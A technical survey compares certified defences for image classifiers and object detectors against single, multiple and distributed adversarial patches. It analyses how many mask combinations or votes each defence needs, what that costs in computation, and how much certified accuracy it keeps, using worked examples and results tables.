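Three patches are enough to escape. On the twelve-cell strip, an attacker can put them on cells 0–1, 5–6 and 10–11. The masks cover cells 0–3, 3–6, 6–9 and 8–11, so any two masks leave at least one patch fully visible. If each fully visible patch can force "cat" by itself, whichever two masks are applied, all the labels are "cat" and the picture passes.

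DorPatch does not need pieces that strong, because most of them stay visible at once. Two of PatchCleanser's masks for a 3% patch hide at most 19% of the picture, so if the pieces are spread evenly, about four fifths of the adversarial area stays visible. For a 12% patch, the masks are 102 pixels wide and a pair can hide 41%, which fits the lower pass rate of 38.1% in that set-up. Spacing the pieces evenly matters more for the pass rate than it did for accuracy. Without it, the pass rate fell from 38.1% to 26.9% with the largest masks, but only from 49.8% to 47.5% with the smallest.

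He and colleagues regard these passes as more dangerous than ordinary errors because they lead users to trust a wrong answer. They report that when the patch area equalled the size PatchCleanser allows for, wrong labels passed the check about as often as clean pictures do, and usually more often.

That does not make any of PatchCleanser's published certificates false, because Xiang and colleagues certify only labelled test pictures and promise nothing "for individual images in the wild". Their version of the check compares every label with the true one, so a wrong label could not pass. The false trust arises when an operator runs the check on incoming pictures and treats a pass as a guarantee.

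Zhou and colleagues do want to certify incoming pictures. If a picture passes the test with pairs of masks, MRCert issues a certificate only if the label also stays the same under every combination of three masks. By the same counting, an attacker would normally need at least four separate patches to get a wrong label certified. But their proof and experiments allow for only one patch in each incoming picture, so they don't cover a distributed patch like DorPatch, which has many pieces.

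### Several patches against object detectors

Attacks on object detectors used several patches well before DorPatch. In a 2020 contest run by Alibaba and Tsinghua University at the CIKM conference, entrants had to hide every object in 1,000 photographs. They could change up to 2% of the pixels in each photograph, in no more than ten connected regions.

The rule on regions still allowed a patch to spread over a large area. *Object Hider* (2020), which describes one of the entries, used patches shaped like a grid of thin lines. A grid counts as one region and changes few pixels, but it spans a much larger area, and a mask would have to cover all of it.

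*RPATTACK* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) used the contest's photographs to compare later attacks with the contest entries. The attacks targeted YOLO v4 and Faster R-CNN, two detectors with different designs. The score for each detector is the share of boxes that disappear, multiplied by a factor that grows from 1 to 2 as the attacker changes fewer pixels. The two scores are added, so the highest possible total approaches 4.

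| Attack | Limit on regions | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| Object Hider | 10 | 2.760 |
| DPAttack | 10 | 2.999 |
| RPAttack | 10 | 3.149 |
| RPAttack | None | 3.573 |

RPAttack starts with a few patches where the detectors are most sensitive, adds more if objects are still detected, and drops pixels that contribute little. Without the limit on regions, it hid 99.9% of the objects from YOLO v4 and 99.6% from Faster R-CNN while changing 0.42% of the pixels. On VOC 2007, a standard detection benchmark, it hid every object from both detectors while changing 0.32% of the pixels.

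In a separate test on VOC pictures of sheep, RPAttack used at most ten regions and hid 99.7% of the objects from YOLO v4 and 98.4% from Faster R-CNN. Judging by its score, it changed about 0.6% of the pixels. With no limit on regions, it hid all the objects and changed about half as many pixels. Huang and colleagues optimised a separate digital attack for each picture, with full access to both detectors and no defence. Their results show how little area an attacker needs when the pieces can lie anywhere, but not whether the attack would work when printed or against a defence that masks patches.

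Attacks on detectors for satellite and aerial photographs put several patches on each object. In *Threatening Patch Attacks on Object Detection in Optical Remote Sensing Images* (2023), the attacker divides each object into an n × n grid of tiles and alters half of them, rounded down. A 3 × 3 grid gives four patches on each ship or vehicle, so even a defence that allows for one patch per object would not cover the attack.

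More recent attacks have also used only one patch to beat defences. In *IAP*, Dutta and Zhang (2025) placed a single square over 14% of an image and coloured it so that people rarely noticed it. Against six empirical defences, it produced the attacker's chosen label on 78.6% to 100% of images. Many of these defences look for a region that stands out, so a patch that blends in is harder for them to find. Byrd Victorica and colleagues tested defences against several patches in one image, and the success rates are reported later with the other multi-patch tests.

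## What it costs to guarantee robustness against several patches

Two of PatchCleanser's masks applied together can hide two distant patches, which no single mask in its set can do. Xiang and colleagues use this to extend their guarantee to K patches, where the defender fixes K in advance. The extension changes the mask set but not the algorithm or the proof. The classifier has to label far more masked pictures, which takes much more computation, and each picture has more of its content hidden.

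### Masks in combination

Let M be a set of masks that covers a single patch, and let M(K) be the set of all products

m₁ ⊙ m₂ ⊙ … ⊙ m_K, with every mᵢ ∈ M.

For any K patches, M contains a mask that hides the first patch, one that hides the second, and so on. The product of these masks hides every pixel the attacker controls and belongs to M(K). M(K) is therefore a covering mask set for K patches, and the double-masking algorithm can use it in place of M.

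Certification applies more masks at once than the first round does. The proof requires the correct label when any two members of the mask set are applied together. Each member now consists of K ordinary masks, so the check covers all combinations of 2K masks.

On the twelve-cell strip, the four masks hide cells 0–3, 3–6, 6–9 and 8–11. For K = 2 they form ten pairs, counting each mask paired with itself. The pair 0–3 and 8–11 hides both of the attacker's patches and gives "dog", so the first-round predictions are no longer all "cat". But certification requires the right label under all four masks at once, and together they hide the whole strip. The strip therefore cannot be certified unless the classifier answers "dog" to a blank strip.

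The defender can fix this with narrower masks. Eleven masks of two cells each also cover every two-cell patch, and any four of them leave at least four cells visible. But using eleven masks raises the number of mask combinations from ten to 66 in the first round and from 35 to 1,001 in certification.

### Counting the combinations

The order of the masks makes no difference, and a mask may appear twice in a combination because one mask can hide two neighbouring patches. With n base masks, the number of combinations of K masks is therefore

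C(n + K − 1, K) = (n + K − 1)! / (K! (n − 1)!).

The table applies this to PatchCleanser's usual 36 masks. Its running times are estimates, scaled up from the 672 milliseconds per image that Xiang and colleagues measured for one patch, or about 19 milliseconds per masked image.

| Patches allowed for (K) | Masked pictures in the first round | Estimated time for the first round | Masked pictures to certify one image |
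|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 0.67 seconds | 666 |
| 2 | 666 | 12 seconds | 82,251 |
| 3 | 8,436 | 2.6 minutes | about 4.5 million |
| 4 | 82,251 | 26 minutes | about 145 million |

Some combinations of three or more masks are duplicates. For example, using mask A twice and mask B once hides the same pixels as using A once and B twice. Even without duplicates, K = 4 needs 66,711 pictures in the first round and about 41 million for certification, which is far too many for most uses.

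The measured time is for one graphics card handling one image at a time. Several cards can share the masked images, so eight cards might finish the first round for K = 4 in a little over three minutes. A service that screens uploaded photographs overnight could perhaps use K = 2, but a car's camera could not, since even 0.67 seconds is long at driving speed.

These times are for the usual case, in which all first-round labels agree and the algorithm stops. Each combination of masks that produces a different label can add up to another full round. Suppose K = 2 and two distant patches each force the same wrong label unless a mask hides the patch completely. Almost every patch position lies fully inside only one of the 36 masks, so only one pair of masks hides both patches and produces a different label from the rest. The algorithm then needs 666 more classifier runs, or 1,332 in all.

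An attacker could slow the system down by designing patches that produce many different labels. In the worst case, the algorithm has to label all 82,251 combinations of four masks. PatchCleanser's alternative second round uses each first-round combination as a challenger at most once, which limits the total work to about twice that of the first round.

Certification is a separate computation that a deployed system does not normally have to run. At the same speed, certifying one image would take about 26 minutes for K = 2, nearly a day for K = 3 and a month for K = 4. Images that fail take less time because the check stops at the first wrong label. These long running times may explain why the two-patch test used 500 images per dataset. A deployed system would need this extra time if its operator ran the check on each incoming image, as Zhou and colleagues do in MRCert for one patch.

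### Ways to reduce the computation

A defender could reduce the 666 classifier runs by using fewer base masks. Nine masks in a 3×3 grid give only 45 pairs in the first round and 495 combinations for certification. But for a patch covering 1% of a 224-pixel image, PatchCleanser's formulas make each of the nine masks 89 pixels wide, and four of them can hide 63% of the picture, compared with at most 24% when there are 36 base masks.

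PATCHCURE reduces the computation needed for each combination of masks, but not the number of combinations. It runs its first layers once on the picture and applies the masks to the features they produce, so only the remaining layers run for every mask. In the fastest version, the repeated part is little more than a weighted sum of the features followed by the final classification step. Xiang and colleagues designed it because strong certified defences already need 10 to 100 times the computation of an undefended classifier.

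The saving has a cost in accuracy. The first layers must draw each feature from a small region of the picture, or a patch would corrupt all the features and no mask could remove its effect. Restricting them in this way gives the classifier less information. The number of features that a patch can corrupt along one axis is

⌈(p + r − 1) / s⌉,

where p is the width of the patch, r the width of the region each feature draws on, and s the distance between neighbouring regions. A second patch elsewhere corrupts another block of features, which the defender has to mask as well.

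### How much of the picture remains visible

Even with unlimited computing power, allowing for more patches would lower certified accuracy, because the masks would hide more of the image. A square patch covering 1% of a 224-pixel image is about 22 pixels wide, and each mask used against it is 55 pixels wide and hides 6% of the image. Certification for two such patches applies up to four masks at once, which can hide 24%. For a single patch with the same total area, each mask hides 8%, and certification applies two at once, which can hide 16%.

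In the two-patch test described earlier, certified accuracy was 6 to 17 points lower against two 1% patches than against one 2% patch, depending on the dataset. Xiang and colleagues point out that the two-patch results are still better than those of earlier defences against one 2% patch. The lead is large on ImageNet, where the best earlier figure was 26.0%, but only 2.5 points on ImageNette.

Setting up the defence for two patches hardly changed clean accuracy, which was 98.8%, 83.8% and 98.6% on the three datasets, within one percentage point of the figures for a single 1% patch. An operator who checked only clean accuracy would therefore miss the drawback of defending against a second patch.

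The hidden area explains only part of the drop. The next table compares four set-ups on ImageNet. The result for the 64×64 patch comes from a separate test.

| Threat model | Masks applied together when certifying | Largest share of the picture hidden | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One patch, 1% of pixels | 2 | 12% | 68.2% |
| One patch, 2% of pixels | 2 | 16% | 63.2% |
| One 64×64 patch, 8% of pixels | 2 | 32% | 46.1% |
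| Two patches, 1% of pixels each | 4 | 24% | 45.8% |

Certified accuracy is about the same for the large single patch as for the two small ones, even though certification for the large patch can hide a third more of the picture. One likely reason is that four smaller masks can cover four separate details, such as a dog's head, tail and paws, whereas two large masks cover two compact areas. The number of mask combinations probably matters too, because an image is certified only if the classifier labels it correctly under every combination, and there are 82,251 combinations for two patches compared with 666 for one.

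A classifier that copes better when parts of an image are hidden should lose less accuracy. A defender preparing for two patches could extend Saha and colleagues' worst-case training from two masks to four, though searching for the worst masks would make training longer.

### One wrap-around mask for two patches

In *ViP* (2022), Li, Zhang and Xie gave what they describe as the first theoretical guarantee for detecting two-patch attacks. They use one large mask at a time, rather than masks made of separate pieces, and treat the picture as if its left edge joined its right edge and its top joined its bottom.

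Joining the ends of the twelve-cell strip puts cells 10–11 next to cells 0–1, so a single mask over those four cells hides both of the attacker's patches. The hardest case is now two patches half a strip apart, such as on cells 0–1 and 6–7, which an eight-cell mask can hide. A set of twelve such masks, one starting at each cell, includes one that hides both patches wherever they are.

ViP applies this to a Vision Transformer, which divides a 224×224-pixel image into a 14×14 grid of tiles, each 16 pixels wide. A patch p pixels wide can touch at most t tiles along each axis, where t = ⌈(p − 1) / 16⌉ + 1. If distances wrap around the edges of the grid, two patches are at most seven tiles apart along either axis, so a window of (t + 7) × (t + 7) tiles can always hide both. There are 196 such windows, one for each starting tile. The transformer can save time by processing only the visible tiles.

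The system returns a label only if all 196 masked pictures receive the same one, and otherwise raises a warning. If a clean picture gets the right label under every window, an attacker cannot change the returned label without triggering the warning, because at least one window hides both patches and the picture masked by that window still gets the right label.

Li and colleagues tested this on ImageNet without training the classifier for the task. The window sizes determine the hidden shares in the table.

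| Tiles a patch can touch | Patch width, pixels | Hidden, one patch | Certified, one patch | Hidden, two patches | Certified, two patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 | up to 17 | 2% | 77.7% | 41% | 42.0% |
| 3×3 | 18–33 | 5% | 74.6% | 51% | 33.3% |
| 4×4 | 34–49 | 8% | 70.9% | 62% | 23.9% |
| 5×5 | 50–65 | 13% | 67.2% | 73% | 14.1% |
| 6×6 | 66–81 | 18% | 62.9% | 86% | 4.8% |

ViP keeps the number of classifier runs low but hides much more of the picture. A 1% patch can touch 3×3 tiles, so ViP certifies 33.3% of images against two such patches. PatchCleanser certified 45.8% against the same number and size of patches, even though it guarantees the right label and ViP guarantees only a warning. The lower figure for the weaker guarantee is striking, even though the two tests used different classifiers and image samples.

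The theorem behind ViP also allows masks made of two separate windows. For patches that touch 3×3 tiles, there are 144 possible windows and 10,440 pairs. Each pair hides at most 9% of the image. At the speed Li and colleagues report for one patch, checking all the pairs would take roughly a minute per image. Certified accuracy would probably be well above 33.3%, since their classifier certified 70.9% of images against one patch when the masks hid 8%.

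The choice of classifier mattered more with two patches than with one. The best results came from a model first trained to fill in hidden parts of pictures. Against two of the smallest patches, it certified 42.0% of images, compared with 22.2% for an ordinary Vision Transformer. Against one patch, it certified 77.7%, compared with 72.0% for an earlier defence that also used an ordinary Vision Transformer.

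The warnings would be a problem in practice because any clean picture on which the labels disagree also triggers one. With 42.0% certified, that would probably happen on about half of ordinary pictures. The accompanying clean accuracy of 83.66% does not reflect these false warnings. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (Gu et al., 2025) makes a similar criticism of certified detection in general, saying that it falls back on its backup procedure too often.

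Recovering the right label from these windows would be much harder, because PatchCleanser's second round would have to apply two of them together. Even for the smallest patches, two windows can hide three quarters of the picture. ViP uses a voting method for recovery, and its recovery certificate covers only one patch.

### Extending the wrap-around mask to more patches

Li and colleagues consider at most two patches, but their geometric argument extends to more. With three patches on a ring of 14 tiles, the largest gap between neighbouring starting points is always at least five tiles. A window that begins just after this gap can hide all three patches if it is t + 9 tiles long. Four patches require a window of t + 10 tiles.

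Three patches of the smallest size therefore require windows of 11×11 tiles, the same size ViP uses for two patches that touch 4×4 tiles each. Because the masks are identical, the certified accuracy of 23.9% also applies to three of the smallest patches. By the same reasoning, the certified accuracy for four of them is 14.1%.

Going from two patches to four raises the number of masked pictures in PatchCleanser's first round from 666 to 82,251. ViP uses 196 masked pictures however many patches the defender allows for, but for the smallest patches, the share of the picture its windows hide rises from 41% to 73%.

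### Whether CertMask covers several patches

*CertMask* also uses k, but for the number of masks that hide each possible patch, not the number of patches the defence allows for. The main experiments set k to 6, so the defence looks for a label that appears exactly six times.

The threat model allows for one patch, but an appendix to *CertMask* extends the guarantee to several patches "provided that they are not spatially dispersed beyond the coverage region". All the patches must therefore fit inside the one rectangle the defence already allows. In the street scene described earlier, the close pair of stickers on the stop sign meets this condition, but the distant pair does not.

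Raising k does not help when two patches are too far apart for any one mask to hide both, because the number of masks that hide both is zero at every k. In tests on ImageNet with one patch covering 3% of each picture, raising k from 1 to 6 lowered certified accuracy from 78.6% to 74.0% and raised clean accuracy from 82.0% to 84.5%.

The saving from dropping the second round is also smaller than it first appears. *CertMask* describes its cost as proportional to the number of masks n, and PatchCleanser's as proportional to n². But the two defences use very different numbers of masks. CertMask needs

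⌈3L / (w − p)⌉ × ⌈2L / (w − p)⌉

masks for k = 6, where L is the width of the picture, w that of a mask and p that of the patch. For a 32-pixel patch and the 48-pixel masks in the experiments, this gives 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks. PatchCleanser needs 36 on a typical clean picture, and even its full certification check has only 666 pairs. Masks 120 pixels wide would reduce CertMask's number to 54 for a 3% patch, but at that mask size its certified accuracy was only about 62%.

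A defender could adapt CertMask to two distant patches by using all pairs of masks, as PatchCleanser does. With 1,176 base masks, this would require checking about 692,000 pairs per image, more than eight times the number of combinations PatchCleanser checks to certify an image against two patches. It would still not settle whether a wrong label can match the expected count.

### Choosing K when the attacker's number is unknown

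A guarantee for K patches also holds for fewer, because one of the combined masks will still hide them all. It does not extend to K + 1. On the strip, suppose a defence is set to K = 2 and three strong patches are spaced so that no pair of masks hides them all. Every first-round prediction is then "cat", so the defence returns "cat". Accuracy against K + 1 weaker patches may still be high, but the certificate gives no lower bound on it.

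Li and colleagues acknowledge that "we cannot restrict how many patches an attacker can use". The two-patch version of ObjectSeeker, which protects object detectors, also requires the defender to choose the number of patches in advance.

Setting K higher than necessary to be safe lowers certified accuracy and adds computation. If the attacker uses one 1% patch and the defender prepares for two, certified accuracy on ImageNet falls from 68.2% to 45.8%, and the first round takes about 18 times as long. Overestimating the size of a single patch does less harm. Preparing for a 64×64 patch when the real one is 32×32, which is four times the area, lowers certified accuracy from about 62% to 46% and takes no more classifier runs.

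The defender also has to guess the shape of the patches, and allowing for several shapes as well as several patches multiplies the computation. Xiang and colleagues tested a defence against any rectangular patch covering up to 1% of the picture, using masks based on six rectangles that together can enclose every such shape. Certified accuracy on ImageNet was 49.8%, compared with 68.2% when the patch had to be a square. This drop is nearly as large as the one from allowing a second patch. With 36 masks for each of the six rectangles, defending against two such patches would require more than 23,000 mask combinations in the first round and about 93 million for certification.

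A defence could also estimate the number of patches from the picture itself. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches*, try to estimate the size of a single patch this way. They start with masks that hide at least a quarter of the picture and shrink them step by step. As long as some mask hides the whole patch, adding a second mask should leave the label unchanged. When no mask passes this test, the masks have become smaller than the patch. PatchCleanser or a similar defence then uses the size estimated from the last two steps.

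The certificate is then only as reliable as the size estimate. Yang and colleagues assume that the patch covers at most a quarter of the picture and that it fools the classifier if even one of its pixels is visible. A real attacker can use a weaker patch. If the classifier recovers the right label when a mask hides only part of the patch, the test can keep passing after the masks have become too small to cover it, and the defence will underestimate the patch's size.

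A defence that estimated K by starting at K = 1 and stopping when all the labels agreed would stop immediately on a picture with two strong patches, because any one mask gives the same wrong label. Starting from a high K and working down, as Yang and colleagues do with size, would avoid this mistake, but the defence would then have to run the round that takes the most computation first on every picture.

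For a distributed patch such as DorPatch, which can have about 30 pieces, no choice of K works with PatchCleanser's 36 masks. Certifying against K patches means testing every combination of up to 2K masks. From K = 18 upwards, one of those combinations contains all 36 masks and hides the whole picture, so the classifier would have to recognise the object in a blank image. Using more and smaller masks would leave some of the picture visible, but there would be far too many combinations to test. SpaNN doesn't require a choice of K, and its computation does not grow with the number of patches, but it is an empirical defence and gives no guarantee.

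## Defences that vote over small parts of the image

De-randomised smoothing classifies an image one narrow strip at a time, with the rest hidden, and returns the most common label. A patch can change the labels only of the strips it touches. Two distant patches defeat a defence that masks a single small part of the image, but against de-randomised smoothing the second patch only takes more votes from the correct label.

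Levine and Feizi (2020) adapted the method in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* from earlier ones that classify a random sample of altered copies of an image and estimate the result of the vote. An image has few enough strips that they could classify all of them and count the votes exactly, hence "(De)Randomized" in the title.

### How the vote gives a guarantee

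The defence classifies an image w pixels wide by voting over bands of b adjacent columns. A band can start at any column and wraps around the right edge, so there are w bands. A classifier trained on such bands labels each one. Let n_c be the number of bands with label c. The defence returns the label with the highest n_c and breaks ties in favour of the label that comes first in the list of categories.

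A patch m pixels wide touches a band if the band starts inside the patch or up to b − 1 columns before it. It therefore touches

D = m + b − 1

bands. At worst, the attacker takes D votes from the leading label and gives D to a rival, which shrinks the lead by 2D. Levine and Feizi prove that no such patch can change the returned label c if

n_c ≥ n_c′ + 2D + [c > c′] for every other label c′,

where the bracket is 1 if c comes later in the list than c′, and 0 otherwise. A lead of more than 2D is thus always enough. A lead of exactly 2D is enough only against rivals that would lose a tie.

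The classifier may also give a band no label, or several. The proof still holds because each band adds 0 or 1 to each label's count. Many bands are blank in MNIST, a set of 28×28 images of handwritten digits. Allowing abstentions and multiple votes raised certified accuracy on MNIST from 22.2% to 53.2%, but made little difference on CIFAR-10.

Levine and Feizi certified 57.6% of CIFAR-10 images against a 5×5 patch, with 83.8% clean accuracy. The earlier defence by Chiang and colleagues certified 30.3%, with 47.8% clean accuracy. On ImageNet, Levine and Feizi certified 13.9% of images against a patch covering about 2% of the picture.

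### Counting votes for several patches

Levine and Feizi prove the rule for one patch, but the same argument works for K patches. Together the patches touch at most K × D bands, so a lead of more than 2KD votes is enough. The table applies this rule to 224 bands, each 19 pixels wide.

| Patches | Total area in pixels | Bands touched, at most | Lead required |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 22×22 (1% of the picture) | 484 | 40 | 80 |
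| One 32×32 (2%) | 1,024 | 50 | 100 |
| Two 22×22 | 968 | 80 | 160 |
| Three 22×22 | 1,452 | 120 | 240 |

The lead cannot exceed 224, so this defence cannot certify any image against three such patches. A better proof would not change this, because the patches can touch 120 of the 224 bands, and an attacker who controls the labels of more than half the bands can win any vote.

Two small patches are much harder to certify against than one patch of the same total area. Each patch spoils the bands that start inside it and the 18 that start just before it, so a second patch elsewhere spoils another 18 in addition to those that start inside it. If all the remaining votes go to one rival, the right label needs votes from 72% of the bands to withstand one 32-pixel patch and 86% to withstand two 22-pixel patches.

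The running time doesn't grow with K, because the classifier always labels 224 bands. In PatchCleanser, by contrast, the number of mask combinations grows steeply with K. The defender doesn't have to choose K before classifying an image, since K affects neither the bands nor the returned label. After the vote, dividing the lead by 2D shows how many patches the guarantee covers. For 22-pixel patches, a lead of 90 votes covers one patch and a lead of 170 covers two.

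The bound is lower when patches share bands. Two patches that touch side by side spoil 62 bands instead of 80. Two patches, one directly above the other, spoil only 40, the same as one patch, because each band runs the full height of the image. A guarantee for one 22-pixel patch therefore also covers stickers at the top and bottom of a stop sign if they lie within the same 22 columns. It doesn't cover stickers at the left and right edges, where an attacker who knows the defence would put them.

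An operator can also check incoming pictures this way without knowing their true labels. The theorem covers any two pictures that differ by one allowed patch, so if an attacked picture has a large enough lead, the clean original would get the same label. Two patches can make this conclusion wrong only if the clean picture's lead was too small to pass the check. For example, they can turn a lead of 79 for "dog" into a lead of 81 for "cat", which passes the one-patch check. If the clean picture would have passed, the attacker needs at least three patches to get a wrong label past the check, the same number as with PatchCleanser's check.

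### Wider bands and smoothed vision transformers

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers*, kept the voting rule but replaced Levine and Feizi's convolutional networks with a Vision Transformer. The transformer classifies narrow bands more accurately, and it processes them quickly because it can skip hidden tiles. With 19-pixel bands and a 2% patch on ImageNet, certified accuracy rose from 18.3% for a ResNet-50 to 38.3% for the largest transformer. Xiang and colleagues reached 62.1% with PatchCleanser, so voting is still well behind masking against one patch.

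Salman and colleagues tested only single patches, but their results give an upper bound for two. Their largest transformer certified 34.3% of images against one patch covering 3% of the picture, which requires a lead of 114 votes. Two 1% patches require a lead of 160, so the same model would certify at most 34.3% of images against them, and probably far fewer. PatchCleanser certified 45.8% in its own two-patch test but needed much more computation.

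The width of the bands matters far more when there are two patches:

| Band width | Clean accuracy | Certified, one 1% patch | Lead required for two 22-pixel patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 69.3% | 43.8% | 160 |
| 25 | 71.1% | 44.0% | 184 |
| 37 | 73.2% | 43.0% | 232 |

Salman and colleagues point out that the 37-pixel bands raise clean accuracy by almost four points while barely lowering certified accuracy. This is true for one patch, but with two patches the required lead exceeds the number of bands, so certified accuracy would be zero.

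Narrower bands allow for more patches but show the classifier less of the object. With 16-pixel bands, three 22-pixel patches require a lead of 222 votes out of 224, so the vote would have to be almost unanimous. Even one-pixel bands would allow for at most five such patches.

Salman and colleagues also saved time by classifying only every tenth band. This cut the time for 1,024 images from 31.5 to 3.2 seconds, compared with 0.67 seconds for an undefended ResNet-50, and lowered certified accuracy against a 2% patch to 36.9%. Skipping bands does not help against more patches, because the total number of votes and the number a patch can change both fall by about the same factor. The formula in their appendix for the number of bands a patch touches leaves out the band width, apparently a misprint, since when no bands are skipped, it gives m instead of m + b − 1.

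### Small squares in place of bands

Voting over full-height bands works poorly against wide patches. Metzen and Yatsura (2021), in *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers*, tested Levine and Feizi's defence on CIFAR-10 with patches 24 pixels wide and one high, and 12 wide and two high. Certified accuracy fell close to zero because, with 32 bands each four pixels wide, certification requires a lead of 54 votes for the first patch and 30 for the second.

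Two 5×5 patches on CIFAR-10 are about as bad. Each touches eight bands, so together they require a lead of 32, which means all 32 bands must vote for the right label. The attacker can still force a 16–16 tie, which the right label wins only if it comes before the rival in the list of categories. Since the attacker can choose the rival, the defence could certify only images from the first of the ten categories. One 9×9 patch covers more pixels (81 instead of 50) but requires a lead of only 24, and Levine and Feizi report that certified accuracy against it stays high.

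Metzen and Yatsura's defence, BagCert, takes votes from small square regions of the image. It uses a convolutional network in which each output depends on only one such region, called its receptive field. The defence converts each output to 0 or 1 for each label, so that no single output can outweigh the others, and then adds them up. One pass through the network produces all the votes.

For a receptive field r pixels wide, a square patch can change (m + r − 1)² votes. BagCert's best CIFAR-10 model has 7×7 fields and 1,024 votes, which gives these required leads:

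| Patches on a 32×32 image | Votes affected, at most | Lead required | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 5×5 | 121 | 242 | 24% |
| One 7×7 | 169 | 338 | 33% |
| Two 5×5 | 242 | 484 | 47% |
| One 10×10 | 256 | 512 | 50% |
| Four 5×5 | 484 | 968 | 95% |

Two 5×5 patches again require a much larger lead than one 7×7 patch of nearly the same total area, but BagCert would probably certify some images against them. It certified 60% of CIFAR-10 images against one 5×5 patch, with 86% clean accuracy, and still certified a useful share against one 10×10 patch. Metzen and Yatsura's main experiments use only one patch, so they don't show how many images BagCert would certify against two.

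They also tightened the certification rule. The 2D rule assumes that every vote a patch can reach was originally for the right label, which is often untrue. Their stricter count looks at the actual votes under each possible patch position. It calculates how much of the lead over a given rival the attacker could remove there as the sum, over all the votes within reach, of

1 + (vote for the right label) − (vote for the rival).

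Each term is 0, 1 or 2. A vote that already goes to the rival class contributes 0, because the attacker gains nothing by changing it. Counting votes this way raised certified accuracy by about three percentage points on CIFAR-10 and from 18.9% to 22.9% on ImageNet, without retraining the model.

The conditions hold for any set of attacked regions, including pairs of patches, but a 32×32 image has about 307,000 ways to place two 5×5 patches. Because no term is negative, K patches can remove at most K times as much of the lead as one patch in the worst position. Instead of checking every combination, a defender can therefore find the most that one patch can remove, multiply it by K, and certify the image if some of the lead over every rival is left. This certifies slightly fewer images but adds almost no computation.

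BagCert took 43 seconds to run certification on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Levine and Feizi's method took 28 seconds with bands, but 788 seconds with small squares because it classifies each square separately.

### Why removing one window is riskier than a plain vote

PatchGuard also uses small receptive fields, but adds up scores instead of votes. Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020) found in *PatchGuard* that patches fool ordinary classifiers partly by producing extremely high scores for the wrong label, which then dominate the total. Their defence looks for such scores and removes them.

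For each possible label, PatchGuard slides a window over the grid of local scores and finds the position where that label's scores have the highest sum. The window is just large enough to hold every score that one patch can affect. PatchGuard deletes the label's scores in that window and adds up the rest. It then returns the label with the highest remaining total.

Suppose a picture of a dog has a total score of 100 for "dog" and 30 for "cat", and a patch adds 500 to "cat". The window with the highest "cat" score then covers the patch, so PatchGuard deletes it, leaving "cat" with at most 30. If the attacker weakens the patch to avoid this, PatchGuard may delete a clean window instead, but only if that window's "cat" score is at least as high as that of the window covering the patch. Either way, the wrong label's final score is at most its score outside the patch. An image is certified if,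 wherever the patch lies, this maximum is below the lowest score that "dog" could have after the deletion.

If two distant patches each add 500 to the score for "cat", PatchGuard deletes the window over one and leaves the other. "Cat" keeps more than 500 and wins easily. PatchGuard's default version for ImageNet has no upper limit on a local score, so one surviving patch can decide the result by itself. In a plain vote, that patch could change at most D votes, however strong it was.

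This weakness depends on the type of score. Xiang and colleagues also applied their masking to band classifiers using confidences between 0 and 1, and this limited range reduces the harm a second patch can do. On ImageNet, this version certified 15.7% of images against one patch covering 2% of the image, compared with 26.0% for the version with unlimited scores.

Salman and colleagues' comparison on ImageNet shows what happens when a single patch is larger than the window:

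| Defence | Certified, 1% patch | Certified, 2% patch | Certified, 3% patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchGuard, window for a 1% patch | 32.3% | 0% | 0% |
| PatchGuard, window for a 3% patch | 19.7% | 19.7% | 19.7% |
| Largest smoothed transformer, 19-pixel bands | 43.8% | 38.3% | 34.3% |

The zeros mean that the proof no longer applies, not that anyone attacked every image successfully. PatchGuard's proof also doesn't apply to two distant patches, because part of the attack again falls outside the window. The smoothed transformer's certified accuracy declines gradually because a larger patch only raises the lead that the winning class needs.

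Xiang and colleagues discuss an extension to several patches. PatchGuard could restore the limit on the wrong label by deleting the K windows that together hold that label's highest score. But this would also delete K windows of evidence for the right label, on top of the K that the attacker had already wiped out.

### When the patches shrink to single pixels

A distributed patch like DorPatch has too many pieces for any of these counts. The extreme case is a sparse attack, which may change a fixed number of pixels anywhere in the picture. Voting over bands does very badly against sparse attacks because a single pixel touches 19 bands, so six scattered pixels require a lead of 228 votes when there are only 224. The same defence certifies 38.3% of ImageNet images against a single square of 1,024 pixels.

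Chiang and colleagues certified images against sparse attacks without voting. Their method, interval bound propagation, computes the lowest and highest values each number in the network could take under attack, layer by layer. An image is certified if the right label's lowest possible final score is above every other label's highest. Scattered pixels need only one pass, rather than one for every patch position. Each number in the first layer is a weighted sum of pixel values between 0 and 1, so changing k pixels can shift it by at most the sum of its k largest absolute weights.

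They compared this with randomised ablation, an earlier method by Levine and Feizi that classifies an image many times, each time from a new random selection of its pixels, and takes a vote. The figures are certified accuracies.

| Pixels the attacker may change | MNIST, interval bounds | MNIST, randomised ablation | CIFAR-10, interval bounds | CIFAR-10, randomised ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
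| 1 | 96.0% | 90.3% | 40.0% | 68.6% |
| 4 | 90.8% | 79.1% | 31.2% | 61.3% |
| 10 | 86.8% | 29.2% | 25.6% | 45.0% |

On MNIST, scattering the four pixels lowered the result only slightly, from the 91.5% that Chiang and colleagues reached against a single 2×2 patch to 90.8%. The CIFAR-10 results are weaker, and clean accuracy with interval bounds was only 37.0% to 48.4%, compared with 78.3% for randomised ablation. The two methods also used very different networks. Interval bounds worked best with a small, fully connected network, and switching to a convolutional one lowered the ten-pixel result on CIFAR-10 from 25.6% to 13.8%.

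Levine and Feizi later evaluated randomised ablation against changes to 25 pixels, the area of a 5×5 patch. Its best setting certified 13.3% of CIFAR-10 images with 95% confidence, whereas band voting certified 57.6% when the 25 pixels formed one square. The randomised ablation guarantee holds for any number of patches of any shape, as long as they change no more than 25 pixels in total, so the defender doesn't have to choose K.

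Accuracy is low because each vote uses so few pixels. In the best setting, the classifier used 25 of the 1,024 pixels at a time, and there was still a 46% chance that at least one of them was adversarial. The method certifies an image only if the correct label's share of the vote exceeds 50% plus that chance, or about 96% in this case. With 50 pixels, the chance rose to 72%, which put the threshold above 100% and made certification impossible.

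The limit depends mainly on the share of the picture that the attacker can change. The DorPatch tests on ImageNet started at 3% of the pixels. At that share, the classifier would have to recognise a photograph from at most 22 of its 50,176 pixels to keep the chance of including an adversarial pixel below 50%.

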